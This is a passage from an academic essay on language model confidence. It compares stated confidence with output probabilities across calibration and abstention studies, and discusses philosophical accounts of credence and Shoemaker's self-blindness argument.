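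Some of the overstatement is an error of scale that researchers can correct without changing the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models. Fitting a curve that converts each stated level to the accuracy observed at that level reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. The low error does not show that the statements were informative, because the same correction would bring the error to zero for a model that always said "95% sure".

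Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers often cannot obtain the output probabilities of commercial ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work that found that stated confidence was also uninformative in seven frontier models, but that finding is only about stated confidence, not how far it departs from output probabilities.

Reasoning models can also depart in the opposite direction, sounding less confident than they are internally. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares the judge's ratings with three estimates of internal confidence. The first combines token probabilities with the network's hidden states, the second uses only the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and the third counts how often the model repeats a step when restarted from the same point. On Humanity's Last Exam,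 a set of expert questions, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time. The judge rated its reasoning 0.545 for decisiveness, which was far too high for its accuracy but lower than all three internal estimates, which were 0.820, 0.607 and 0.700 respectively.

How closely the prose appears to follow internal confidence also depends on which of the three estimates is used. Over whole answers, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with the estimate from the most likely tokens, but only 0.104 with the estimate from repeated sampling. The token-based estimate is an average of logarithms, divided by 8 and limited to the range 0 to 1, rather than a probability. A different divisor would therefore have changed the apparent gap between the prose and the model's confidence.

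### The same answer in different contexts

Even a plain output probability depends on choices of this kind. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared two common ways to read the probability of a multiple-choice letter. One uses the letter's probability unchanged, and the other divides it by the total probability of all the valid letters. Suppose a model gives 0.06 to "A", 0.02 to "B" and most of the rest to "The", because it was about to write a sentence. The probability of "A" is then 0.06 by the first method and 0.75 by the second. Switching methods changed the ECE by 0.149 on average.

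Kim and Kang's prompt experiment shows how much the text before an answer affects the comparison between output probability and stated confidence. They used Tian and colleagues' prompt to ask their five instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from four datasets. Each reply contained a guess and a stated probability. Kim and Kang kept both fixed while changing the text before the guess, so any change in the comparison must come from the output probability.

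The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset for four contexts. The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.702 throughout.

| Text before the guess | Average output probability | AUROC of output probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
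| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Full prompt that had produced the guess | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Moving the word "Answer:" made little difference, but adding an instruction to give a short guess made a large one. This is plausibly because a tuned model tends to answer in a sentence when a question comes without instructions. The single word "Canberra" is then an unlikely reply however confident the model is that Canberra is the capital, so its probability mostly reflects style. An instruction to be brief removes much of this effect. Asking for a confidence figure hardly affected the ranking of the answers.

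The gap in AUROC between stated confidence and output probability changed by an average of 0.189 from the first context to the last, more than its original average size of 0.145. The output probabilities discriminated better in the last context in all 20 combinations. The context therefore changed how the scores ranked the answers, not just the scale of the scores.

The gap in ECE was originally 0.304 and changed by an average of 0.287, but in no consistent direction. Whether a higher output probability is better calibrated depends on how often the model is right. An average probability of 0.732 is much closer than 0.149 to an accuracy of 0.65, but 0.149 is closer to an accuracy of 0.30. Accordingly, the output probabilities were better calibrated in the last context in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 0.5, and in none where it was below 0.5.

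Changing the context reversed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations by ECE and in 8 by AUROC, counting only reversals too large to be sampling noise. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large. Two careful studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and answers. This may explain some of the early disagreement, since Ni and colleagues read the probabilities under a prompt that also asked for confidence, while Tian and colleagues sampled answers with a prompt that did not.

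Stated confidence varied with the context too. Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with other answers and asked only for the probability. On trivia questions, models gave two correct forms of the same answer probabilities that differed by 11 points on average. They gave the correct answer only 6 points more than a wrong answer from another model, and they gave their own wrong answers about the same probability as the correct ones.

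### What remains of the gap

Whether a report matches the output probability therefore depends on the context in which that probability is measured. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and that the choice should depend on how the score will be used. For judging a report, the best candidate is the prompt under which the model gave the answer, because the report is about that answer and follows it in the same reply.

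In that context the models still overstated their confidence, though by much less than in others. Their stated confidence averaged 0.913 for right answers and 0.813 for wrong ones, so the overall average must be 8 to 18 points above the average output probability of 0.732. When the output probability of the same answers is measured after the bare question, the gap is 66 to 76 points. In the original context, stated confidence also did worse on average than output probability by both standard measures, with an ECE of 0.433 compared with 0.308 and an AUROC of 0.702 compared with 0.757.

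The original context also biases the score upward, because the model chose each answer there for having probable tokens in that context. Kim and Kang compared these answers with answers the same models gave when told to be brief. The two sets had nearly equal output probabilities after the bare question, but the original answers scored 19 points higher in the original context. Measuring in this context may therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

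These difficulties affect the gap on MMLU-Pro less, because the model answers with a single letter and the prompt lists the options. When Kim and Kang used this format, changing the context moved the gap in ECE by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, and it never changed which score discriminated better. For the fifth model, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap shifted by 0.148 and 0.343. Their questions were also much easier than those in MMLU-Pro, so the gap may be less stable there. Even so, the choice of context alone is unlikely to explain an excess of 25 to 60 points.

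The finding that stated confidence figures fall in a narrow range also holds up, since it does not depend on how output probabilities are read. Xiong and colleagues found this in 2023, and Ferdous found it in a different kind of model three years later.

Base models reacted less to the change of context. In the base versions of Kim and Kang's five models, the gap moved by 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, and the output probabilities discriminated better in the original prompt in only 9 of 20 combinations. This fits the explanation from style, because a model that has not learned to follow instructions should change its answering style less when the instructions change. The evidence is weak, however, because the base models often ignored the requested format, so only 12% of the questions were usable for one model and 16% for another. Three of the five also had no conversation format, so their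 prompts were different. A shift of 0.14 is still large, so base models do not have a single output probability for each answer either.

### Whether preference tuning widens the gap

There is good evidence that preference tuning changes output probabilities, but much less that it moves them away from stated confidence. A direct test would measure output probabilities and stated confidence before and after tuning, for the same answers in matching contexts. Tian and colleagues show that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's output probabilities, but they asked only tuned models to state their confidence.

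Kumar and colleagues found that agreement increased across a series of OpenAI models. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation between stated confidence and output probability was about 0 for the model they call GPT-3, 0.13 to 0.19 for a version trained on instructions, 0.25 to 0.40 for a version that had also undergone RLHF, and 0.35 to 0.47 for GPT-4. This counts against the idea that tuning generally weakens the connection. However, the models may differ in other ways, and Zephyr-7B, which its developers tuned with DPO, had correlations between −0.14 and 0.15. A higher correlation can also accompany a larger overstatement, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the answers.

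The clearest case of training that widened a gap involved examples of reasoning rather than preferences. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares two instruction-tuned models with versions that other researchers had trained further on long examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B's prose fell from 0.959 to 0.584, while the estimate of its internal confidence from hidden states and token probabilities hardly changed, from 0.911 to 0.925. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.884 to 0.642. The training had taught the model to write with more hesitation and self-correction, and almost all of the new gap came from this change in its prose, which now understated its internal confidence.

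Many base models rarely state a readable confidence, so it is hard to measure whether tuning widens the gap between stated confidence and output probabilities. In Kim and Kang's tests, the base version of Llama-3-8B gave a readable guess and probability for 16% of the questions, and the tuned version did so for all of them. Tuning taught the model to state a probability, so a before-and-after comparison would cover only the 16% of questions for which the base model gave one.

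## Whether output probabilities are degrees of belief

Whether an output probability is a credence depends on what makes a number someone's degree of belief, and philosophers disagree about this even for people.

### Accounts of credence

One family of accounts ties credence to action. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, described the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". The simplest measure is the price a person will pay for a bet, such as 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. But the price depends on more than credence. Someone who disapproves of gambling will pay nothing, and a stranger's offer of very good odds on a horse may make the buyer doubt that the horse will win.

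Ramsey therefore replaced money with the value that the agent places on outcomes. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a certain outcome of value *v* and a gamble that yields *g* if a proposition is true and *l* if it is false. The agent's credence in the proposition is then

$$c = \frac{v - l}{g - l}.$$

For the ticket, *v* is 0.7, *g* is 1 and *l* is 0, so the credence is 0.7. The formula works only for agents with preferences. Eriksson and Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, object that a Zen monk might have no preferences and still find some things more likely than others. They argue that both betting and preference accounts fail, and that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no definition in other terms. Their objection matters here because it is unclear whether a language model has preferences.

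Credences should also cohere. For instance, a person's credences in a proposition and in its negation should add up to 1. People often violate this, so coherence is better seen as a standard for credences than as a condition for having them. A model's output probabilities always sum to 1 over the possible next tokens, but this is coherence between strings rather than propositions. The probabilities of "yes" after "Is it raining?" and after "Is it dry?" come from separate distributions and need not add up to 1.

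A third requirement is that credences respond to evidence. This can't be enough, because a spam filter's score rises with each suspicious word and few people would call that score a belief.

Interpretivists such as David Lewis hold that an agent's credences and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. But several combinations may fit equally well. A man who carries an umbrella may think that rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. An interpreter who assumes that the agent is rational will also tend to find rational credences, whether or not the agent has them.

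Even if none of these accounts works as a definition, we can use each as a test of whether a state is a credence. There would be little reason to call a state a credence if it did not guide action, change in response to evidence or help explain the model's behaviour.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75% confident. Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean this literally. Researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, so the statement can't be shorthand for one about which token follows which. Many also say they want models to be honest about their own confidence. That is more than wanting useful numbers, because a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person. If researchers do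 mean it literally, their statements are false unless models have credences, but this doesn't show that models have them.

Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credence" to mean a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, as it does in people, but that could exist in a computer rather than a brain. They give little weight to models' own reports, because models learn to mimic human language. A better argument would be that credences best explain what models can do, such as describing a simulated space after moving through it by text commands, but statistical patterns in language might explain that too.

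Probes offer somewhat stronger evidence, since they can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. But the information they use might belong to an attitude other than belief. If a model had stronger desires for true propositions, a probe could use those desires to predict truth equally well. A state can also represent a proposition as true without representing it as true to a degree.

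Their epistemic claim is that the usual methods might fail to measure credences even if models have them. Stated confidence depends on a random draw, so a model that says 75% might have said 90% on another run. This objection shows only that single reports are noisy, and researchers can ask the same question many times.

Answer frequencies in repeated sampling depend on the temperature, which the user chooses. A temperature near zero makes a model repeat one answer however unsure it is. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the training temperature, usually 1, without excluding unlikely tokens, but they still see no positive reason why the frequencies should reveal a credence. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives part of such a reason, since it explains why a base model's answer frequencies should match its accuracy. However, it doesn't connect those frequencies to a state that guides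 the model's behavior.

Language models assign output probabilities to tokens, so a further rule is needed to derive credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions. Suppose a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it assigns 0.50 to "Yes", 0.06 to "Sure", 0.14 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.18 to irrelevant tokens. Taking "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.50 but arbitrarily ignores "Sure". Adding "Sure" gives 0.56, but the affirmative and negative answers then sum to only 0.70. Dividing by that sum gives 0.80, but this ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with the rest.

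In practice, a prompt that allows only two answers avoids most of this difficulty, because a model that follows the instruction assigns little probability to other words. It does not remove any effect of how the question is worded.

### One proposition in many wordings

Models can give different probabilities in response to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Suppose the values for "yes" are 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing either one as the model's degree of belief would be arbitrary, and so would averaging them without a reason for the weights. Some philosophers think a person can believe something under one description and doubt it under another. Lois Lane, for example, believes that Superman can fly but doubts that Clark Kent can. The two questions about Fincher are too similar for that explanation to apply.

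People also answer differently when a question is reworded, but we don't conclude that they have no credences. We treat their answers as imperfect evidence of an underlying state. Researchers can treat a model's output probabilities the same way, but then they have to give up the claim that the probability *is* the credence. It would only be a rough measurement of the underlying state, because the text before an answer can change its probability so much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* notes that shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question changed both GPT-4o's accuracy and its confidence.

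### What people write and what is true

The second hard case is the myth that humans use only ten percent of their brains. A base model might give this claim a probability of 0.8 because people repeat it so often. If output probabilities are credences about the world, the model largely believes the myth. But the 0.8 is a good estimate of how the text will continue, and a model can have that credence about the text without believing the claim about brains, just as an actor can be certain of the next line of a play without believing it.

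The same model might give the claim a low P(True), its probability of calling the claim true when asked. P(True) is a better candidate for the model's credence about brains. But it is still an estimate of how a text continues, in this case a text in which someone marks claims as true or false, so it tracks the truth only to the extent that such texts do. After preference tuning, it may also reflect what raters like to read.

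Changing the format therefore cannot fully separate a belief about the world from a prediction about text. A more promising approach, suggested by the action-based accounts, is to test whether the model's actions depend on the output probability when a mistake would matter.

### Whether confidence guides abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when not to answer. The researchers turned 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

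In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of four answers. The researchers recorded the output probability of the chosen answer, then showed each model its answer in a separate prompt and asked it to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In Phase 2 they added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. The researchers could therefore use confidence from Phase 1 to predict abstention, since the option to abstain had not influenced it.

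GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. It abstained more often when its output probability had been low, and this effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models and added information that the output probability lacked, even though stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the calibration error and AUROC of each measure. "Scaled" probabilities have been adjusted by temperature scaling, and in "recalibrated" reports each stated level has been replaced by its observed accuracy. The researchers fitted both corrections on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

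| Model | ECE: raw output | ECE: scaled output | ECE: raw report | ECE: recalibrated report | AUROC: scaled output | AUROC: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.681 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

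The paper describes the reports as less well calibrated, but it compares raw reports with scaled probabilities. The reports are better calibrated in three of the four models when both are raw, and in all four when both are corrected. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.005 to 0.032 for recalibrated reports, but its table has 0.001 for GPT-4o.) The reports' weakness is their discrimination, which recalibration can't fix.

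The predictions of abstention were far from perfect. The researchers measured their fit by pseudo-R², which is 0 when predictions are no better than the average abstention rate and approaches 1 as they become perfect. For GPT-4o, pseudo-R² was 0.044 with only the question's difficulty and wording, 0.153 after adding the scaled output probability, and 0.215 after also adding stated confidence.

### Steering and instructed thresholds

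To test whether confidence causes abstention rather than only predicting it, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activations directly in Phase 3. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it did so weakly, and computed the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations while it responded to 500 other questions reduced abstention to as little as 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to as much as 66.5%. Without steering, the rate was about 28%.

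This is weaker evidence about credence than it appears. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the steering may have changed Gemma's willingness to answer rather than its confidence in any answer. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer, and citing this shift comes close to restating the effect rather than explaining it.

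In Phase 4, the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. This comes closer to Ramsey's method, because the threshold at which a model is indifferent between answering and abstaining should give its credence as a number. For GPT-4o, a scaled output probability of 80% corresponded to an indifference point of only about 46%. Either the model's credence is well below its scaled probability, or it treats mistakes as especially bad, or it follows the instruction imperfectly.

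Phase 2 leaves a similar ambiguity. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a scaled probability of 77%. If a right answer is worth 1 to the model, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, then by Ramsey's formula a credence of 0.77 at that point implies that *k* is about 3.3. But a credence of 0.5 and a *k* of 1 would produce the same choice. Abstention is therefore good evidence of which answers a model is more confident in, but poor evidence of how confident it is in each.

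### Commitment and correctness

The lead researcher, Kumaran, followed up with *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well each measure of confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

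Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence format. Scaled output probabilities predicted both about equally well. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the output probability could account for. In models that don't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. The comparison is less reliable for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning and may not show in the probability of the final answer.

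In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later commit to that answer or abstain, although the question about committing had not yet appeared in the context. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The steering experiment also avoided the main flaw of the earlier experiment. Kumaran derived a direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, collected before abstaining was an option, and removed the part shared with output probability. Steering Gemma towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma rarely abstained anyway.

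Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit more than it estimates correctness. On Ramsey's account, this link to commitment is a reason to think that stated confidence expresses a credence. The weaker link to correctness does not count against this, because a credence can be inaccurate. Someone who is 95% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time will bet on them as if nearly certain, so their reports will predict their bets better than they predict the truth.

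But readiness to commit also depends on values, so a cautious person and a bold one may have the same credence and behave differently. To separate credence from values, an experimenter could vary the penalty for a mistake and check that the supposed credence stays the same while the decision changes. Kumaran made a limited attempt at this by removing a cautionary clause from the prompt. The models abstained less overall, and stated confidence still predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. This result does not show how much stated confidence reflects credence and how much it reflects boldness.

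### How confidence responds to evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o against rules from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of probability. If *H* is a hypothesis, *E* some evidence and θ the background information, then *E* supports *H* exactly when

$$P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta).$$

Evidence against *H* should lower the probability of *H*, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The researchers added passages of each kind to questions and measured the model's confidence by asking it, by reading its token probabilities and by sampling its answers.

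Supporting evidence raised confidence as measured by all three methods. On science questions, it raised GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 0.925 to 0.986. Conflicting evidence lowered the average from 0.925 to 0.875, as it should, but the researchers found no other case in which it lowered confidence significantly. Irrelevant passages, which should have had no effect, lowered the average to 0.861.

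These failures are hard to interpret because the rules apply to a fixed hypothesis, while the experiment measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. In one of the researchers' examples, conflicting evidence leads a model to replace "mitochondria" with "chloroplasts" at a confidence of 0.8. That number doesn't show how far its confidence in "mitochondria" has fallen, so a model that updated perfectly could fail the test. A proper test would measure confidence in the same answer before and after the model sees the evidence.

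A further experiment compared stronger and weaker evidence for the correct answer, such as a reputable source and an anonymous post. Stated and sampled confidence were higher with the stronger evidence, but token probability was not, possibly because both passages contained the answer. A model that copies a phrase from its prompt may give it a high probability whoever wrote it, so this is another way the probability of a text can differ from a belief about the world. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people, so the results also cannot show whether the models are less coherent than ordinary believers.

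### Three candidates for the credence

The output probability is the most familiar candidate for a model's degree of belief. In the abstention experiments, it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than reported confidence does, and it predicts when models abstain. But the raw probability predicts abstention much less well than the scaled one, with a pseudo-R² of 0.063 rather than 0.153 for GPT-4o. Keeling and Street treat the training temperature of 1 as the natural setting, but the scaled values used temperatures of 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. The researchers had to find these temperatures using questions with known answers. A defender could reply that the scores used to compute the probabilities guide the model, and that converting them to raw probabilities merely squeezes them together near 1. But then the credence is no longer the output probability, and the figure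 in the claim that a model is "70% sure" has no obvious source.

The state underlying a model's stated confidence is another candidate for its credence. This state appears to influence whether Gemma 4 commits to an answer, and stated confidence responded to the strength of evidence when token probability did not. If this state is the credence, the model that says "95% sure" may be sincerely overconfident rather than self-blind. One objection is that a credence has to be about a particular proposition. In Kim and Kang's experiment, models stated roughly the same probability for their own wrong answers as for the correct ones. People can also be equally sure of incompatible answers on different occasions, but a state that hardly varies with the answer looks more like a general readiness to stand by what one has said than a credence.

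The remaining possibility is that the output probability and the report both imperfectly reflect a richer state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports this with probes on Gemma 3's activations just before it answered. The activations predicted both measures of confidence, and adding either measure to the activations barely improved the prediction of the other. The activations also contained information, missing from both measures, about whether the model would later abstain.

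This is the best supported of the three, mainly because the output probability and the report each leave out something that helps to predict the model's behaviour. It is also the least definite. A network's activations contain a lot of information, so it is not surprising that they predict behaviour better than two numbers do, and that information need not form a single state. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 may differ in this respect. Kumaran found that the directions for stated confidence and output probability nearly coincided in Gemma 3, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). In the corresponding layers of Gemma 4, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.48, and the part of each direction not shared with the other affected abstention.

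If the richer state is a credence, the difference between stated confidence and output probability doesn't measure how unfaithful the model's report is, because neither number is the credence. To show that the state is a credence, researchers would need to find a quantity that stays fairly stable when a question is reworded, changes with evidence about a particular answer, and shifts the model's answer, report and willingness to commit together.

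## Shoemaker's argument against self-blindness, for belief and for degrees of belief

Establishing that someone has credences does not settle whether she could be blind to them. Shoemaker's argument is mainly about plain belief, which a person either has or lacks, and it needs some changes before it can apply to degrees of belief.

*Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott, 2017) quotes Shoemaker's 1988 definition of a self-blind creature. Such a creature has the concepts of belief, desire and intention, and it matches a normal person in intelligence, rationality and conceptual capacity, but it can discover its own beliefs, desires and intentions only "in a third-person way". A dog does not qualify because, although it may believe that dinner is coming, it presumably lacks the concept of belief. Self-blindness so defined resembles ordinary blindness, since a blind person is as rational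 as anyone else and lacks only one source of information.

Self-blindness requires a complete lack of first-person access. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) explains that a soldier who notices the pain of a wound only after the battle is not self-blind, because he has only failed to introspect on one occasion. Parrott makes a similar point about belief, that all of us sometimes lack first-person access to some of our beliefs.

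Shoemaker argues against what he calls the *broad perceptual model* of introspection. On this model, our mental states cause our beliefs about them, and they exist whether or not we know about them, just as trees exist whether or not anyone sees them. If beliefs are independent in this way, a creature could have beliefs but lack the mechanism that detects them. If Shoemaker is right that no such creature is possible, the model is false.

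### The argument about George

Shoemaker imagines George, a rational man who has the concept of belief but can learn about his own beliefs only as an outsider would. The argument has five steps.

1. George sees that there is something wrong with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". The sentence could be true, since it can rain without George believing it. But anyone who sincerely asserts the first half expresses the very belief that the second half denies. (This is *Moore's paradox*, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.) Seeing the problem takes only an understanding of assertion and belief, which George has.
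2. Because he is rational, he avoids such sentences.
3. He also sees that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
4. Nothing he says or does therefore distinguishes him from a person with ordinary self-knowledge.
5. If self-blindness left no trace, we could not be sure that it wasn't the normal human condition. Shoemaker thinks it better to conclude that George was never self-blind.

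George can even use "I believe" as a hedge. If he has only a hunch about where his lost keys are, he can say "I believe they're in my office", as anyone would.

One objection is that George's evidence could lead him to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", the kind of sentence he is supposed to avoid. Byrne and Paul imagine someone whose cat has come in soaking wet and who has heard a forecast of rain, but who is leaving without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. The cat and the forecast suggest that it is raining, while his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. In this position, George would be puzzled, and his puzzlement would reveal that he is self-blind.

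Shoemaker replies that the evidence about George's beliefs includes his evidence about the weather. Someone with such good evidence of rain almost certainly believes it is raining, so George has probably just mislaid his umbrella. But Byrne and Paul point out that having this evidence involves believing that the cat is wet. George can take it into account only if he already knows one of his own beliefs, and we cannot assume that a self-blind man does. He could still refuse to say the paradoxical sentence because he knows it is always a bad thing to say, but Shoemaker has not explained why George wouldn't be puzzled.

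### How George answers the question about belief

The third step relies on the *transparency method*, in which you answer a question about your own belief by considering the world. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as you would if they asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne turned this observation into the rule "If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*", which Fricke (2018) discusses in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*.

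Anyone who follows the rule ends up with a true belief about herself. To apply it she must take *p* to be true, so she believes *p* even if she is wrong about the weather. The inference still looks terrible, because the fact that it is raining is hardly evidence that any particular person believes it. The philosopher Matthew Boyle calls the inference "mad". The corresponding rule for other people ("if *p*, believe that Fred believes that *p*") often fails, since Fred may not have looked outside.

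However, George might only be learning what to say. In 2009 Shoemaker offered what he called a "zany argument" for how a rational person could get from *p* to "I believe that *p*". If *p* is true, it is in George's interest to act on it, which includes letting others know that he believes it so that they can cooperate with him. He should therefore say that he believes it. Fricke objects that this reasoning gives George a belief about what he should say, not a belief that he believes *p*. Byrne and Paul similarly ask why this isn't just a way of faking self-knowledge.

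Shoemaker was inclined to answer that if everything is as if a creature knows its own beliefs, then it does know them. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a seminar handout, questions this inference because people can confabulate and others usually defer to what they say about themselves. Parrott defends Shoemaker against the charge of behaviourism. He reads Shoemaker as claiming that rationality alone enables George to ascribe beliefs to himself when he should, and would do so even if George sometimes chose to deceive people.

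Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, accuses Shoemaker of confusing self-knowledge with introspective awareness. Kind argues that the third-person evidence available to George can account for the facts about Moore's paradox. George could therefore know what he believes without being introspectively aware of it.

This objection succeeds if George works out his beliefs from evidence that others could use equally well. It is weaker if he uses the transparency method, which reveals only his own beliefs. If he can use that method, he has more than third-person access, so he isn't self-blind on the 1988 definition. In 1994, however, Shoemaker defined self-blindness as a lack of *introspective* access, and it is debatable whether looking at the weather counts as introspection.

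Even if Shoemaker's argument succeeds completely for George, it might show little about other people. Byrne and Paul compare him to people with red-green colour blindness, many of whom never notice their condition because they use "red" and "green" so well by relying on other cues. Their success does not show that nobody has red-green colour vision. Similarly, George's reasoning might be a back-up for an inner sense that most people have.

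### Whether belief includes awareness of belief

Shoemaker took the impossibility of self-blindness to support a *constitutive view*, on which a rational thinker's beliefs and her awareness of them are not wholly separate states. On Boyle's version, believing *p* and believing that one believes *p* are the same state under two descriptions. On Shoemaker's, the belief that one believes *p* contains the belief that *p* as a part. A rational person who believes *p* and has the concept of belief needs nothing more, on his view, to believe that she believes it.

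The MIT handout notes that, on this version, nobody can falsely believe that she believes *p*, because the belief about herself would be missing an essential part. Shoemaker says that apparent counterexamples are cases of contradictory beliefs. On his account, a man who says he believes that his colleagues are competent but checks all their work believes both that they are competent and that they are not.

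Parrott agrees that self-blindness is impossible but denies that this supports the constitutive view. An example in the guide to Shoemaker's lectures shows why the inference is doubtful. Necessarily, every human who is short-lived by our standards lives for less than 120 years. This follows from the restriction to short-lived humans, not from the nature of human beings, who might have lived for 200 years. Similarly, if every rational thinker with the concept of belief has access to her beliefs, that may be because of the nature of rationality rather than the nature of belief.

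Parrott gives an explanation of this kind. Suppose I notice that I keep checking my locks and hurrying home, and conclude that I believe my neighbourhood is unsafe. My behaviour is good evidence that I have this belief but no evidence that it is true, so I may have no good reason for it. A rational person cannot relate to all her beliefs in this way. When she judges that there is no reason to believe something, she normally stops believing it at once, and this requires her to treat her beliefs as her own view of the facts. She therefore needs first-person access to them, although a belief and her awareness of it can still be separate states.

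Parrott's explanation seems better than Shoemaker's because it leaves room for ordinary mistakes. It says that a rational person is disposed to form true beliefs about her attitudes, and dispositions sometimes fail to operate. If Parrott is right, the argument about George does not settle how belief and awareness are related, even if it works.

### Revising beliefs and cooperating with others

Shoemaker also argued that rational people need self-knowledge to revise their beliefs. Suppose someone believes *P*, and believes that if *P* then *Q*, and then finds evidence that *Q* is false. According to Shoemaker, she must see that the three propositions are inconsistent and also that she believes them, or at least has some reason to, because many inconsistent sets of propositions are no concern of hers.

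Fricke replies that she need only notice that there are good reasons for each proposition and that the propositions cannot all be true, which she can do by thinking about the subject matter alone. Likewise, if I open the drawer where I thought my key was and find it empty, I lose one belief and gain another without thinking about my beliefs.

Shoemaker accepts that some belief revision is automatic, but says that a person who has to investigate needs to know what she believes, for instance to decide which experiment to run. Fricke agrees that scientists use such knowledge but doubts that it has to be first-personal, since they record what they think in notes and publications that anyone can read. Shoemaker also argues that without self-knowledge a person would be a mere battleground for her beliefs, with no active part in deliberation. Fricke finds this picture less absurd than Shoemaker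 does, because the insights that change our minds often seem to happen to us.

Shoemaker also argues from cooperation. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* quotes his claim that people who work together need to tell each other what they believe and want. If I had to work out my beliefs from my behaviour, my partners might as well do it themselves. Charles Siewert objected in 2003 that animals could cooperate by *revealing* their attitudes without representing them, as a frightened animal warns others by its posture. He thinks self-knowledge is needed more specifically for justifying one's actions to others. A person who cites beliefs she doesn't have will give reasons that don't fit what she does, and others may come to distrust her.

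These arguments show that self-knowledge is useful, perhaps indispensable for some activities. They do not show that a rational creature without it is impossible.

### "It's 70% likely, but I'm 95% confident"

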